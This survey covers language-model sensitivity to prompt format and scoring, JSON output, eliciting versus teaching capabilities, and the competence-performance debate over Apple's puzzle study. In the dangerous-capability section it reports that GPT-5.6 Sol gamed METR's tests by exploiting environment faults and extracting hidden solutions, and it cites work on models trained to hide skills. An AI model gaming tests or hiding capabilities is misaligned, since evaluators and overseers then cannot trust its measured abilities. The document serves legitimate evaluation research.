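Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known measurements of format sensitivity in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts for a prompt by varying the separators, spacing, capitalization of labels such as "Answer", and numbering of options, but never the wording. They drew ten formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and tested Llama 2 and Falcon models with one or five worked examples in the prompt.

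The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and several tasks had gaps of more than 70. Each task had about 1,000 items, so chance would give an average range of at most 5 points even with different items for each format, and Sclar and colleagues used the same items for all formats. In one task, where the model had to name the kind of stereotype in a passage, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent. Random guessing among the four kinds would have scored 25 percent, so the format with colons must have led the model toward wrong labels.

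Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) didn't remove the gaps between formats. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points in a search over 320 formats. No format suited every model. When either the 13-billion-weight or the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 beat the other by at least two points in one format, switching to another format reversed the result by at least two points about 14 percent of the time.

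The range of scores also depends on how many formats are tested. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the range by at least five points for about 17 percent of tasks. Ranges from studies that sampled different numbers of formats therefore can't be compared directly, and the worst of 20 formats may not be the worst possible.

Other studies found effects of similar size. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which rephrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

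### Right answers scored as wrong

Some of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Sclar and colleagues used two scoring methods: checking whether the model's text began with the expected answer, and checking which permitted answer the model rated most probable. A single small format change moved accuracy by five points or more in 24 percent of cases with the first method and 11 percent with the second.

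Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring methods cause much of the reported sensitivity to prompt format. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by a second language model, the judge, which was given the question and the correct answer and decided whether each response was right. With the usual scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable.

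For multiple-choice questions, however, Hua and colleagues changed both how the model answers and how its answer is scored. The usual method compares the probabilities of the options without letting the model write a response, while the judge reads a written response. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model answer in its own words. Their results on competition mathematics isolate the judge's effect better, since the model wrote out its answer under both methods. A carefully written program that simplifies expressions before comparing them gave scores about as stable as the judge's, so a judge isn't always necessary.

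Stable averages can also hide unstable answers. Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark in all 12 templates. On 73 percent of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. On the rest, it depended on the template, although the gains and losses nearly canceled out in the average. Romanou and colleagues measure this by splitting the variance of the results into two parts:

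Var(Y) = variance of the items' average scores + average variance within an item

Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and an item's average score is its average over the formats. If a model scores 80 percent in every format because it always fails the same fifth of the items, the second part is zero. If it fails a different fifth each time, and gets every item right in 80 percent of the formats, the first part is zero. The range of scores across formats is zero in both cases, so it's worth keeping the results for individual items to tell them apart.

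Scoring errors do most harm when they are more common in some formats than in others. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) first scored mathematics answers with a program that extracted each answer and compared it with the answer key. The program rejected "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when the key had "3,5,7". A judge reversed the program's rejection of 3.3 percent of all free-text answers and 10.5 percent of all answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. The program's errors therefore lowered Markdown's score by about seven points more than free text's.

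A model used as a judge is also sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models had to choose the better of two responses. Two equivalent instructions led to the same choice on only eight of ten questions for one model and seven of ten for the other. Comparing an answer with a key is much easier, but an evaluator should still measure the judge's sensitivity, as *JudgeSense* (2026) argues, instead of assuming there is none. For sums, a few lines of code can replace the judge by removing commas and spaces and comparing two whole numbers.

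### What JSON does to reasoning

Programs that use language models often need answers in JSON. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that requiring this format damages reasoning. They tested five models with nine prompt variants per format. On school word problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5 percent in free text and 23.4 percent when it had to fill in a given JSON template. It scored 87.0 percent when asked for JSON without a template. On some classification tasks, strict formats improved results, perhaps because they limit the possible answers.

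These results have several causes. About 60 percent of Haiku's JSON answers to the word problems contained parsing errors, which may account for most of its drop in accuracy. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it had to answer before writing any steps. A small model has the same difficulty when it must write the highest digit of a sum first.

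In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt, who works for a company that sells software for structured output, objected that the prompts were unequal. One JSON prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool or mention JSON. With a better prompt for both conditions, Llama 3 8B scored 77 percent on the last-letter task when software enforced the JSON format and 73 percent when it didn't. The difference of about six questions out of 150 is too small to show that structure helps, but the result contradicts the large loss. Kurt also rescored one set of recorded answers from the original study and found 35, 57 or 61 percent correct, depending on which program read them. The 61 percent came from rules that Kurt wrote after looking at the answers a stricter rule had missed, so an evaluator who does this should test the rules on other answers.

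Fan separated more of the causes by using 100 hard competition problems and a long JSON template with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. As a control, Fan also requested the same content in ordinary prose. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Free text | Same content in prose | Long JSON template |
|---|---|---|---|
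| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku's loss came mostly from the length limit, which cut off half of its JSON answers at 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84.0 percent. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so its loss needs another explanation. Fan suggests that keeping track of the format competes with the reasoning. Both models recovered most of the loss when they could reason freely first and then convert the result to JSON.

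Sonnet's score on the long template was not stable. It first scored 93 percent, but only 60 and 63 percent when Fan repeated the test later, while its scores in the other formats hadn't changed. Fan suspects a change in the company's servers. An evaluator who had tested free text in one month and JSON in another would have blamed the format for the 30-point drop.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick compared free text with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. Asking for a format lowered the scores of six open models by 0.9 to 6.6 points on average. Among the commercial models, GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points, but the newer GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast gained between 1 and 3. Knowing that a format is JSON is not enough to predict its effect, since Haiku did slightly better here with a simple template and a limit of 8,192 tokens, but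 lost 36 points in Fan's test with a long template and a quarter of the token limit.

Software can also enforce a format by blocking every token that would break its rules. In *The Format Tax*, the open models lost an average of 3.9 points when asked for a format and another 1.6 when it was enforced. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points, while asking for JSON without enforcing it changed the accuracy of three models by less than six points in either direction. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics under enforced XML because it filled the answer field with phrases such as a promise to solve the problem, instead of an answer. Enforcement therefore does little harm to most models but severely harms a few, and the effect on a particular model and format can only be found by testing.

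### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Romanou and colleagues measured the range of scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks under several kinds of change. The models had to answer with a letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. The table gives the average range in points.

| Model | Typos and spacing errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases | Average |
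|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 16.6 | 3.2 | 12.7 |

The second column, which covers added spaces, quotation marks and new lines, comes closest to testing format alone. On these changes, the two commercial models' scores varied far less than those of the small Llama model from 2024. Typos hurt all four models about equally, but unlike format changes, they damage the text of the question. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so the ranges include some random variation. A single change altered the models' relative ranking in 63 percent of cases, because models with similar scores can change places after small shifts.

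Reasoning before answering seems to make models less sensitive to how a prompt is written. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt contained just the question, another also described an expert and a method, and a third limited the answer to a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 percent with all three, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0. For these two models, an equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than two points between prompts. Scores this close to 100 leave little room for variation, but two small reasoning models that scored between 56 and 64 percent also varied by no more than 1.5 points, although their results were too noisy to prove equivalence. The study used only three prompts, and none of them changed the layout of the question itself.

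Large effects still turn up in older and smaller models. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four open models from 2024 with five ways of requesting an answer. Scores ranged across these formats by an average of 2.4 points for Qwen2.5 72B and 76 points for Microsoft's Phi-4. Phi-4 usually began its JSON answers with the marks for a block of code, and the scoring program could read only 2.8 percent of those answers. Mehta also limited answers to 24 tokens, which leaves little space for such marks and almost none for reasoning, so these results reflect the ability to follow instructions within a short limit more than the ability to solve problems.

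Sensitivity to layout and wording has shrunk in the strongest models, to a few points on most tests from 2025 and 2026. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also reports that larger and instruction-tuned models are less sensitive than others in the same family. It is hard to say how much sensitivity has shrunk, because the newer studies use different tasks, different prompt changes and often better scoring than Sclar and colleagues did. Nobody has yet run their 2023 formats on models from 2023 to the present with the same scoring method. Most of the tests also use ordinary questions in familiar notation, so they don't show whether a model is equally steady on long sums with unusual digit grouping.

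### The best format or the average

The score in the best format measures how well a model can solve a problem when someone has found a good way to write it. This score is useful to an engineer who controls the prompt, or to anyone who wants to know what the model is capable of. The best of many scores is partly luck, so it needs a second test on new problems. In the example with 20 equally good formats, the top format scores about 85 percent on the first test and about 80 percent on the second.

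The average score across formats estimates how well the model will do in a format that nobody has tuned. This estimate is meaningful only if the sampled formats resemble the ones people use, and common formats should count for more than rare ones. Sclar and colleagues point out that someone who builds a system around one fixed format can test only that format. For uses where a failure would harm people, they recommend reporting the full range of performance that an ordinary user might encounter.

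Suppose one model gets 95 percent of sums right when the numbers contain commas but averages 60 percent across all formats, while another gets 85 percent right in every format. A company should choose the first model if it can make sure the numbers contain commas, either because its own software writes all the sums or because it can rewrite the numbers its customers type before the model receives them. Otherwise, it should choose the second.

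## Telling a capability drawn out from one newly taught

A model that fails at long addition in every format an evaluator tries may still be able to add. If it succeeds after getting more help, such as solved examples, room to write out steps, or further training, the help may have brought out a skill the model already had, or it may have taught the skill. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls training elicitation if it makes an already reachable behavior more reliable, and creation if it brings a previously unreachable behavior within reach. A better score doesn't establish which of the two happened, and neither does knowing whether the model imitated solved examples or learned from rewards.

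"Reachable" needs a limit on effort, because a model gives almost any text at least a small probability. There are nine million seven-digit numbers, so a model that gets a seven-digit answer right once in 100 attempts isn't guessing at random. But it may lack part of the skill, since a model that works out five digits and guesses the other two would succeed just as often.

### From rewording to further training

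The table lists kinds of help from light to heavy, for sums with seven-digit answers.

| Help | Example | New information for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording or a new layout | commas in long numbers | none about addition, if a fixed rule makes the change |
| Worked examples | five solved sums in the prompt | the expected form of the answer, and at most 23 bits per answer |
| Room to reason | permission to write steps | none, unless the prompt also explains the method |
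| Tools | a Python interpreter | the whole method, ready to run |
| Light further training | 1 to 100 solved sums | the same kind as worked examples, but stored in the weights |
| Heavy further training | thousands of solved sums | enough to teach some models from nothing |

Five seven-digit answers contain about 116 bits, less than 15 characters of text. That is far too little to store a table of sums, but it can show the model what kind of answer is expected. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) notes that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2×2" are all reasonable replies to a question about 2+2. A model that can already add may need only one example to learn which kind of reply to give.

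If the model can use a Python interpreter, it only has to pass along the two numbers to be added. A correct answer is then no evidence that the model can add, though it may be all that matters to users who have the same tool. An evaluator who uses the answer key to pick the best of several attempts also supplies information. With 100 attempts, this is at most 6.6 bits per problem (the base-2 logarithm of 100).

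Some failures persist despite a lot of help. Lee and colleagues' small model dropped a digit from four-digit sums even with every intermediate step supplied, and it still did so when the prompt also contained a fully solved four-digit sum.

### Help that contains the method

Results are hardest to interpret when the format does part of the problem. When commas improved GPT-3.5's long sums, they probably revealed an existing skill, because separators in the wrong places didn't help and the model could insert the right ones itself. The detailed scratchpad is harder to interpret. A line such as "units: 8+7+0=15, write 5, carry 1" spells out column addition, so a model that can only add single digits and follow a pattern might complete the rest. Wei's grid supplies even more of the solution, because its layout already contains much of the multiplication.

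One check is whether a person who can't add could prepare the help. That person could insert commas but couldn't write correct carries. The check is imperfect because the same person could also put index hints beside the digits, and those hints line up the columns, which is the part of addition that small models fail to extend to longer numbers.

### Four controls

| Control | Sign of an existing skill | Sign of teaching |
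|---|---|---|
| Train a fresh model of the same design on the same examples | the fresh model fails | the fresh model does as well |
| Scramble the answers, hints or steps | the gain remains | the gain disappears |
| Test problems that the examples don't cover | the gain extends to them | the gain stops where the examples stop |
| Plot accuracy against the number of examples | accuracy rises after a few | accuracy stays low for hundreds or thousands |

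If a model with random weights learns the task, the examples are enough to teach it, and the pretrained model's success is no longer evidence that it already had the capability. If the model with random weights fails, pretraining must have contributed something, but perhaps only parts of the skill, such as copying digits.

Lee and colleagues got an unusually clear result with unrelated examples, which work like thorough scrambling. They trained their small model from scratch on addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and square root in random order, then put different kinds of text before the test question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

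| Text before the question | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 72.8 | 14.3 |
| Solved problems of the same kind | 96.5 | 79.6 | 15.4 |
| Solved sines | 97.1 | 81.8 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary prose | 88.7 | 68.9 | 15.5 |

Putting a list of sines in the prompt raised a model's accuracy on addition by nine points, even though the list contains nothing about how to add. The model had already learned to add, but a question without examples didn't bring out its full ability. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of problems had followed one another so often in training that any solved problem made the test question look familiar. In another of their models, trained only on addition, examples with wrong sums helped almost as much as correct ones.

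If the gain disappears with scrambled examples, the conclusion is less certain. The correct examples may have taught the model something, or a capable model may have treated the wrong sums as a pattern to continue.

A model that learns a new skill from examples often can't apply it to problems of lengths the examples didn't cover. Lee and colleagues trained the small model on 7,655 reversed sums of one- and three-digit numbers, and it couldn't add two-digit or four-digit numbers. If a pretrained model learned from the same examples and could then add numbers of every length, the examples alone probably wouldn't explain that ability. The evaluator should still give a fresh model the same test, because some formats teach a method that works on longer problems.

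The first points on the plot matter most, because a plot that started at 1,000 examples would miss an early jump in performance. Lee and colleagues also trained a small model on a mixture of Shakespeare and sums. One solved sum in the prompt improved its addition considerably, and further examples added little, as we would expect if the example only identifies the task.

### Measuring the information in bits

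Donoway and colleagues turn the plot into a measure of how much a model learns from its training examples. They call it excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the penalty on example i just before the model first trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average penalty on new problems. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty −log p is in bits. The sum is large if the model keeps predicting the examples poorly. Subtracting n · L removes what the model still can't predict at the end and leaves what it learned and can apply to new problems.

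Suppose two models start by guessing among 1,000 possible answers, which gives a loss of about 10 bits per sum. Model A can already add, and five examples are enough to show it what the task is. Model B can't add, and learns to after 2,000 examples. After these examples, both models answer every sum correctly.

| Examples | A: total bits | A: bits per example | B: total bits | B: bits per example |
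|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 0.02 | 20,000 | 8 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 0.0025 | 20,000 | 1 |

Donoway and colleagues studied open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. They report that the information per example falls from the start when training elicits a capability the model already has, but rises before it falls when training teaches a new one. When they shuffled the answers among the questions, excess description length (EDL) fell to nearly zero, however much the models trained.

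They also tested the interpretation by first teaching the models a related skill, such as multiplication in another notation. The information needed for the target task then fell by a factor of 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. *Bits That Count* finds that a few bits from a single example are often enough to elicit much of a model's best performance.

Limiting how many weights can change gives similar evidence. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully retrained one. At 32 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 3,200 bits, equivalent to 400 characters of text. Closing 95 percent of the gap takes thousands or tens of thousands of weights.

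A model's penalty can fall quickly at the start of training even when the model can't do the task. If every answer in the training data begins with "The answer is", a model that can't add soon lowers its penalty by learning to write those words. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, and it doesn't show how a model arrives at its predictions. A low total may only mean that the format makes the task easy to learn, so the comparison with a fresh model is still needed.

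### GPT-3 learning to add

Lee and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-3 on addition. Given only the question, the largest version, Davinci, got 2 percent of sums right. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved all three versions notably, so they could already do more than their answers to the bare question showed. They were then trained on 1,000 solved sums for four passes. All three got more than 99 percent right when the training sums included detailed scratchpads. After training on plain sums, Davinci got 34 percent right, the mid-sized Curie 1.4 percent and Ada 0.3 percent.

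The near-perfect scores are the weakest evidence of a hidden skill, even though they look like the strongest. The small model with random weights also reached perfect accuracy from 1,000 detailed scratchpads, so these examples can teach addition to a model with no earlier training. The three versions were very different but scored almost the same, which also suggests that the accuracy came mostly from the examples.

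Davinci's 80.9 percent in the reversed format is better evidence about its earlier training, because the small model could hardly add after 1,000 reversed examples. The comparison is rough, since Davinci is far larger and may need fewer examples for that reason alone. Lee and colleagues made a closer comparison with GPT-2, Davinci's predecessor, by training it on addition from both random weights and OpenAI's pretrained weights. The pretrained weights gave better results, but this doesn't show whether GPT-2 had already learned to add or had only learned useful parts of the task. Pretraining another copy on text without any sums would help distinguish these possibilities.

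The best format for learning from scratch isn't always the best for elicitation. Reversal helped all three versions with addition but hurt them on subtraction. Curie, for example, scored 24.1 percent on subtraction in the plain format and 6 percent in the reversed one. Small models, too, often did worse when switched from one format to another than when trained from random weights.

But nothing in the arithmetic explains why Davinci's plain scores are so much higher on subtraction than on addition. Details of the training may matter as much as the format here. An evaluator who wants to bring out a skill should try the familiar format first. If a model fails in an unfamiliar format after a little training, that is weak evidence that it lacks the skill.

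### Tests that require more than the skill

Babies of six to nine months look toward an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. Psychologists call the things a test requires beyond the skill being tested, such as speaking, task demands. In arithmetic, turning a sum into a story about apples mostly adds task demands, while using larger numbers makes the problem itself harder.

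Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands hurt weaker models more. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, none of which had further training as a chatbot. Each of four tasks had a more and a less demanding version:

| Task | More demanding | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | write the answer | give the right option the highest probability |
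| Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | write the answer | give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | answer a question about which word comes next | continue the passage itself |
| Telling good grammar from bad | say which of two sentences is correct | give the correct sentence a higher probability |

The gap between the two versions was generally larger for smaller models. A statistical test confirmed this for every task except the trick questions. The Pythia models, which had trained on about a tenth as much text as most of the others, largely didn't follow the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on two of the tasks at ten points during its training, and it improved earlier on the less demanding versions.

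Guessing may explain part of the gap on the first two tasks. A model that lacks the capability will rarely write the right answer, but will pick it from two options half the time. On the trick questions, the small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but gave other answers much higher probabilities. The grammar task doesn't have this problem, because guessing scores 50 percent in both versions.

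These were base models of 2023 and early 2024, and larger models already handled the extra demands better, so the lesson applies mainly to small models and to early stages of training. To test addition, an evaluator could check whether a small model gives the correct answer, 11831536, a higher probability than several wrong answers. The wrong answers should have the same length and last digit as the correct one, or the model could choose correctly by adding only the units digits.

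### Elicitation in tests for dangerous capabilities

Underestimating a model's skill matters more when the skill is dangerous, such as attacking computer systems. A developer may release a model because tests didn't find the skill, and someone else may then bring it out. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to elicit a capability the model already has, while teaching it one it lacks takes more information.

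The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Its researchers treat elicitation as an experiment. They choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test problems out of the material they use to improve the model. They then look for obvious failures they can fix, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They report negative results as well as positive ones. The institute also considers who might misuse the model, because attackers differ in prompting skill and computing power.

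METR, an organization that tests advanced models, also works from observed failures. According to Pulse Augur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks*, a machine-written summary, the guidelines call for basic elicitation, then a study of how the model fails, then targeted work on those failures. Deciding which failures to fix is difficult. A failure is spurious if, for example, the model adds correctly but writes the answer in words that the scoring program can't read. Dropping a carry is a real failure, and an evaluator who corrects it has done part of the addition. METR warns in its 2024 guide that treating real failures as spurious leads evaluators to overestimate the model's capabilities.

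What an outside evaluator can establish depends on its access to the model. METR (2026) reports that for its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up Codex, the software through which the model works on code. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account.

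Even with this access, METR couldn't get a reliable measurement. It was estimating a time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the software tasks a model can complete by how many hours they would take a person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited faults in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, so the environment supplied some of its answers. The estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted these attempts.

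Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two common methods: prompting a helpful-only model, which hasn't learned to refuse requests, and training a model for the particular dangerous task. Prompting is convenient because the same model can be used for many tests. A failure is usually more informative after training, since training can find changes that no prompt writer would think of, but a success is harder to interpret because the training may have taught the skill. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on models trained to hide a skill and found that further training worked best.

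A failed attempt means little unless the method can succeed, so the evaluator should also try it on a skill that the model certainly has. A report of a negative result should then state what the evaluator tried and where the attempts stopped. For addition, it might read:

The version of the model without safeguards solved none of 200 random ten-digit sums in any of 20 formats. Each prompt included five solved examples, and the model could write up to 8,000 tokens of steps but had no calculator. Training on 100 solved sums didn't help, although the same procedure brought out a different skill the model already had. The evaluators didn't try larger training sets.

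A model that scores 0 out of 200 in any one of these formats could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That limit applies only to the conditions in the report. It doesn't show that the model can't add, because that claim would also cover prompts and training sets that nobody has tried.

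## Deciding whether a failure comes from the model or the format

A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has slipped. If the same person can't understand Mandarin, it is because they never learned it. Cognitive scientists call the underlying knowledge or ability competence, and what someone does on a particular occasion performance. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, and Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers need it when they compare people with machines.

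When psychologists interpret a failure, they distinguish between lacking an ability and being unable to show it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they look longer at objects that float in the air than at objects that rest on a surface, apparently in surprise. So they do expect unsupported objects to fall, and they may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, which might be due to the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

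Firestone describes an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, that called a pattern of bars and swirls a crossword puzzle. It had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which makes its answer seem less absurd. When people had to choose from such lists, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict. But some failures remain under fair conditions. Nine image networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same did little or no better than chance, even though they had the same two possible answers as people, who find the task trivial.

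Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction to language models. Performance is how closely a model's behavior meets the standard for success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They describe three things that can hide a competence:

- The test may demand an unrelated skill, as in the experiments of Hu and Frank.
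- The model may have too little computation available when it answers. One experimental model can run its internal calculation any number of times before it writes a word. After a few rounds it filled a blank in a sentence with "jars", and after more rounds with the correct "glow sticks".
- Another process in the network may interfere. Some small transformers learned a general method for addition with remainders but still got new sums wrong, until further training removed the answers they had memorized earlier.

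It can be hard to agree on what counts as "ideal conditions." Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (the answer is MNQ). Language models matched or beat the average person on these. When other researchers shuffled the alphabet, the models did worse, and the researchers concluded that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders of the models replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting letters, which models do badly without a Python interpreter. Another test score can't settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about whether counting is part of the task.

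### Three views of the same failure

One view is that a failure in an ordinary format is a real limit of the model, because people write their problems in ordinary formats. A customer who types a sum into a chat window doesn't add commas to the numbers or know that they might help. Finding a good way to write a problem is also part of solving it, so a model that needs a person to do this has solved only part of the problem.

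Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) hold a version of this view in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models on puzzles without any tools to find out whether a model can carry out logical steps by itself. They ask how a model that can't do this could write complex code or coordinate several tools. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, takes a similar position on its latest test. It believes that an AI able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person should be able to pass the test using only a minimal interface.

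The opposite view is that if reformatting removes a failure, the failure was never a limit of the model. The weights are the same before and after, so they must already have contained what the model needed. The commas that fixed GPT-3.5's long sums, for example, contained no arithmetic. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, interprets Apple's results this way, and Wei's argument about multiplication goes further. Millière and Rathkopf, more cautiously, hold that later findings can overturn the evidence from both successes and failures. The argument from unchanged weights also works only if the model still has to solve the problem itself in the new format.

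Others hold that a capability belongs only to a model together with its format and tools, because weights do nothing by themselves. Any test also needs a prompt, a length limit and a harness, which is the software that determines what tools a model can use and what it remembers between requests. Even a bare prompt is a choice of setup, and users always reach the model through some setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) comes close to this view when it says that tests rarely measure models in isolation. But it also says that much of its model's confusion was "not inherent to the model itself", which assumes that the model has abilities apart from its harness.

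People who hold these views can agree on every test score. Shojaee and colleagues disagree with Lawsen about whether writing out every move is part of solving a puzzle. ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about whether a model should have to decide for itself what to remember. Anyone who assigns capabilities only to whole systems can leave both questions open, but must explain why a result in one setup should help predict results in another.

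### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n+1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | depends on the boat |
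| Blocks World | rearrange n stacked blocks into a given pattern | roughly proportional to n |

The tests covered reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each problem size. The main models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move in the final list.

Each model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. On River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, a problem that takes 11 moves. As the puzzles got harder, the models wrote more reasoning at first, but they wrote less near the point of failure, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models hadn't developed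 reasoning that generalizes.

Lawsen, who says that Claude Opus did most of the writing, raised several objections. The most damaging was that Shojaee and colleagues had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and had counted every answer to them as a failure. The instructions for Blocks World also asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than one of any length, although the scoring accepted either.

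Lawsen also argued that long solutions exceeded the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000. But eight disks take only about 2,600, so the limit can't explain why models failed at that size. An earlier version of the reply had put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. Lawsen's revised explanation is that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

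Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and those with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Stopping early would only shorten the list of moves, so it can't explain a wrong one. Length also can't explain failures on a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves.

### Writing a program or making the moves

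Lawsen's main experiment changed the form of the answer. Instead of listing the moves for 15 disks, the models had to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The full list has 32,767 moves, but the method behind it is short:

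```
To move n disks from A to C:
  move the top n-1 disks from A to B
  move disk n from A to C
  move the n-1 disks from B to C
```

A program that follows this method calls itself to do the first and third lines. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the models' training data, so a model could reproduce one from memory. They compare the test to a mathematics exam, in which a student can't submit a program's output in place of the working.

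Asking for a program instead of a list of moves changes the task as well as the format, because the computer that runs the program makes all the moves and the model no longer has to keep track of the disks. Lawsen showed that the models could write down the method, while Apple showed that they couldn't reliably carry it out for hundreds of moves. These findings are compatible, and together they explain why putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi, since the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues found that it didn't help with Checker Jumping either, whose solution is probably less familiar, so the models seem to have had trouble carrying out the steps there too.

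*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. It tested two leading models on logic circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, both failed on deep circuits. When they could write and run code, their accuracy fell much less as depth increased. The paper's explanation is that running code changes the computation the model itself has to do.

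### Whether a sudden collapse needs a special explanation

Errors compound over moves as they do over the tokens of a long answer. A model with accuracy p per move solves a puzzle of L moves with probability p^L. Each extra disk doubles L, so the solve rate falls steeply even when the error rate per move is constant. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

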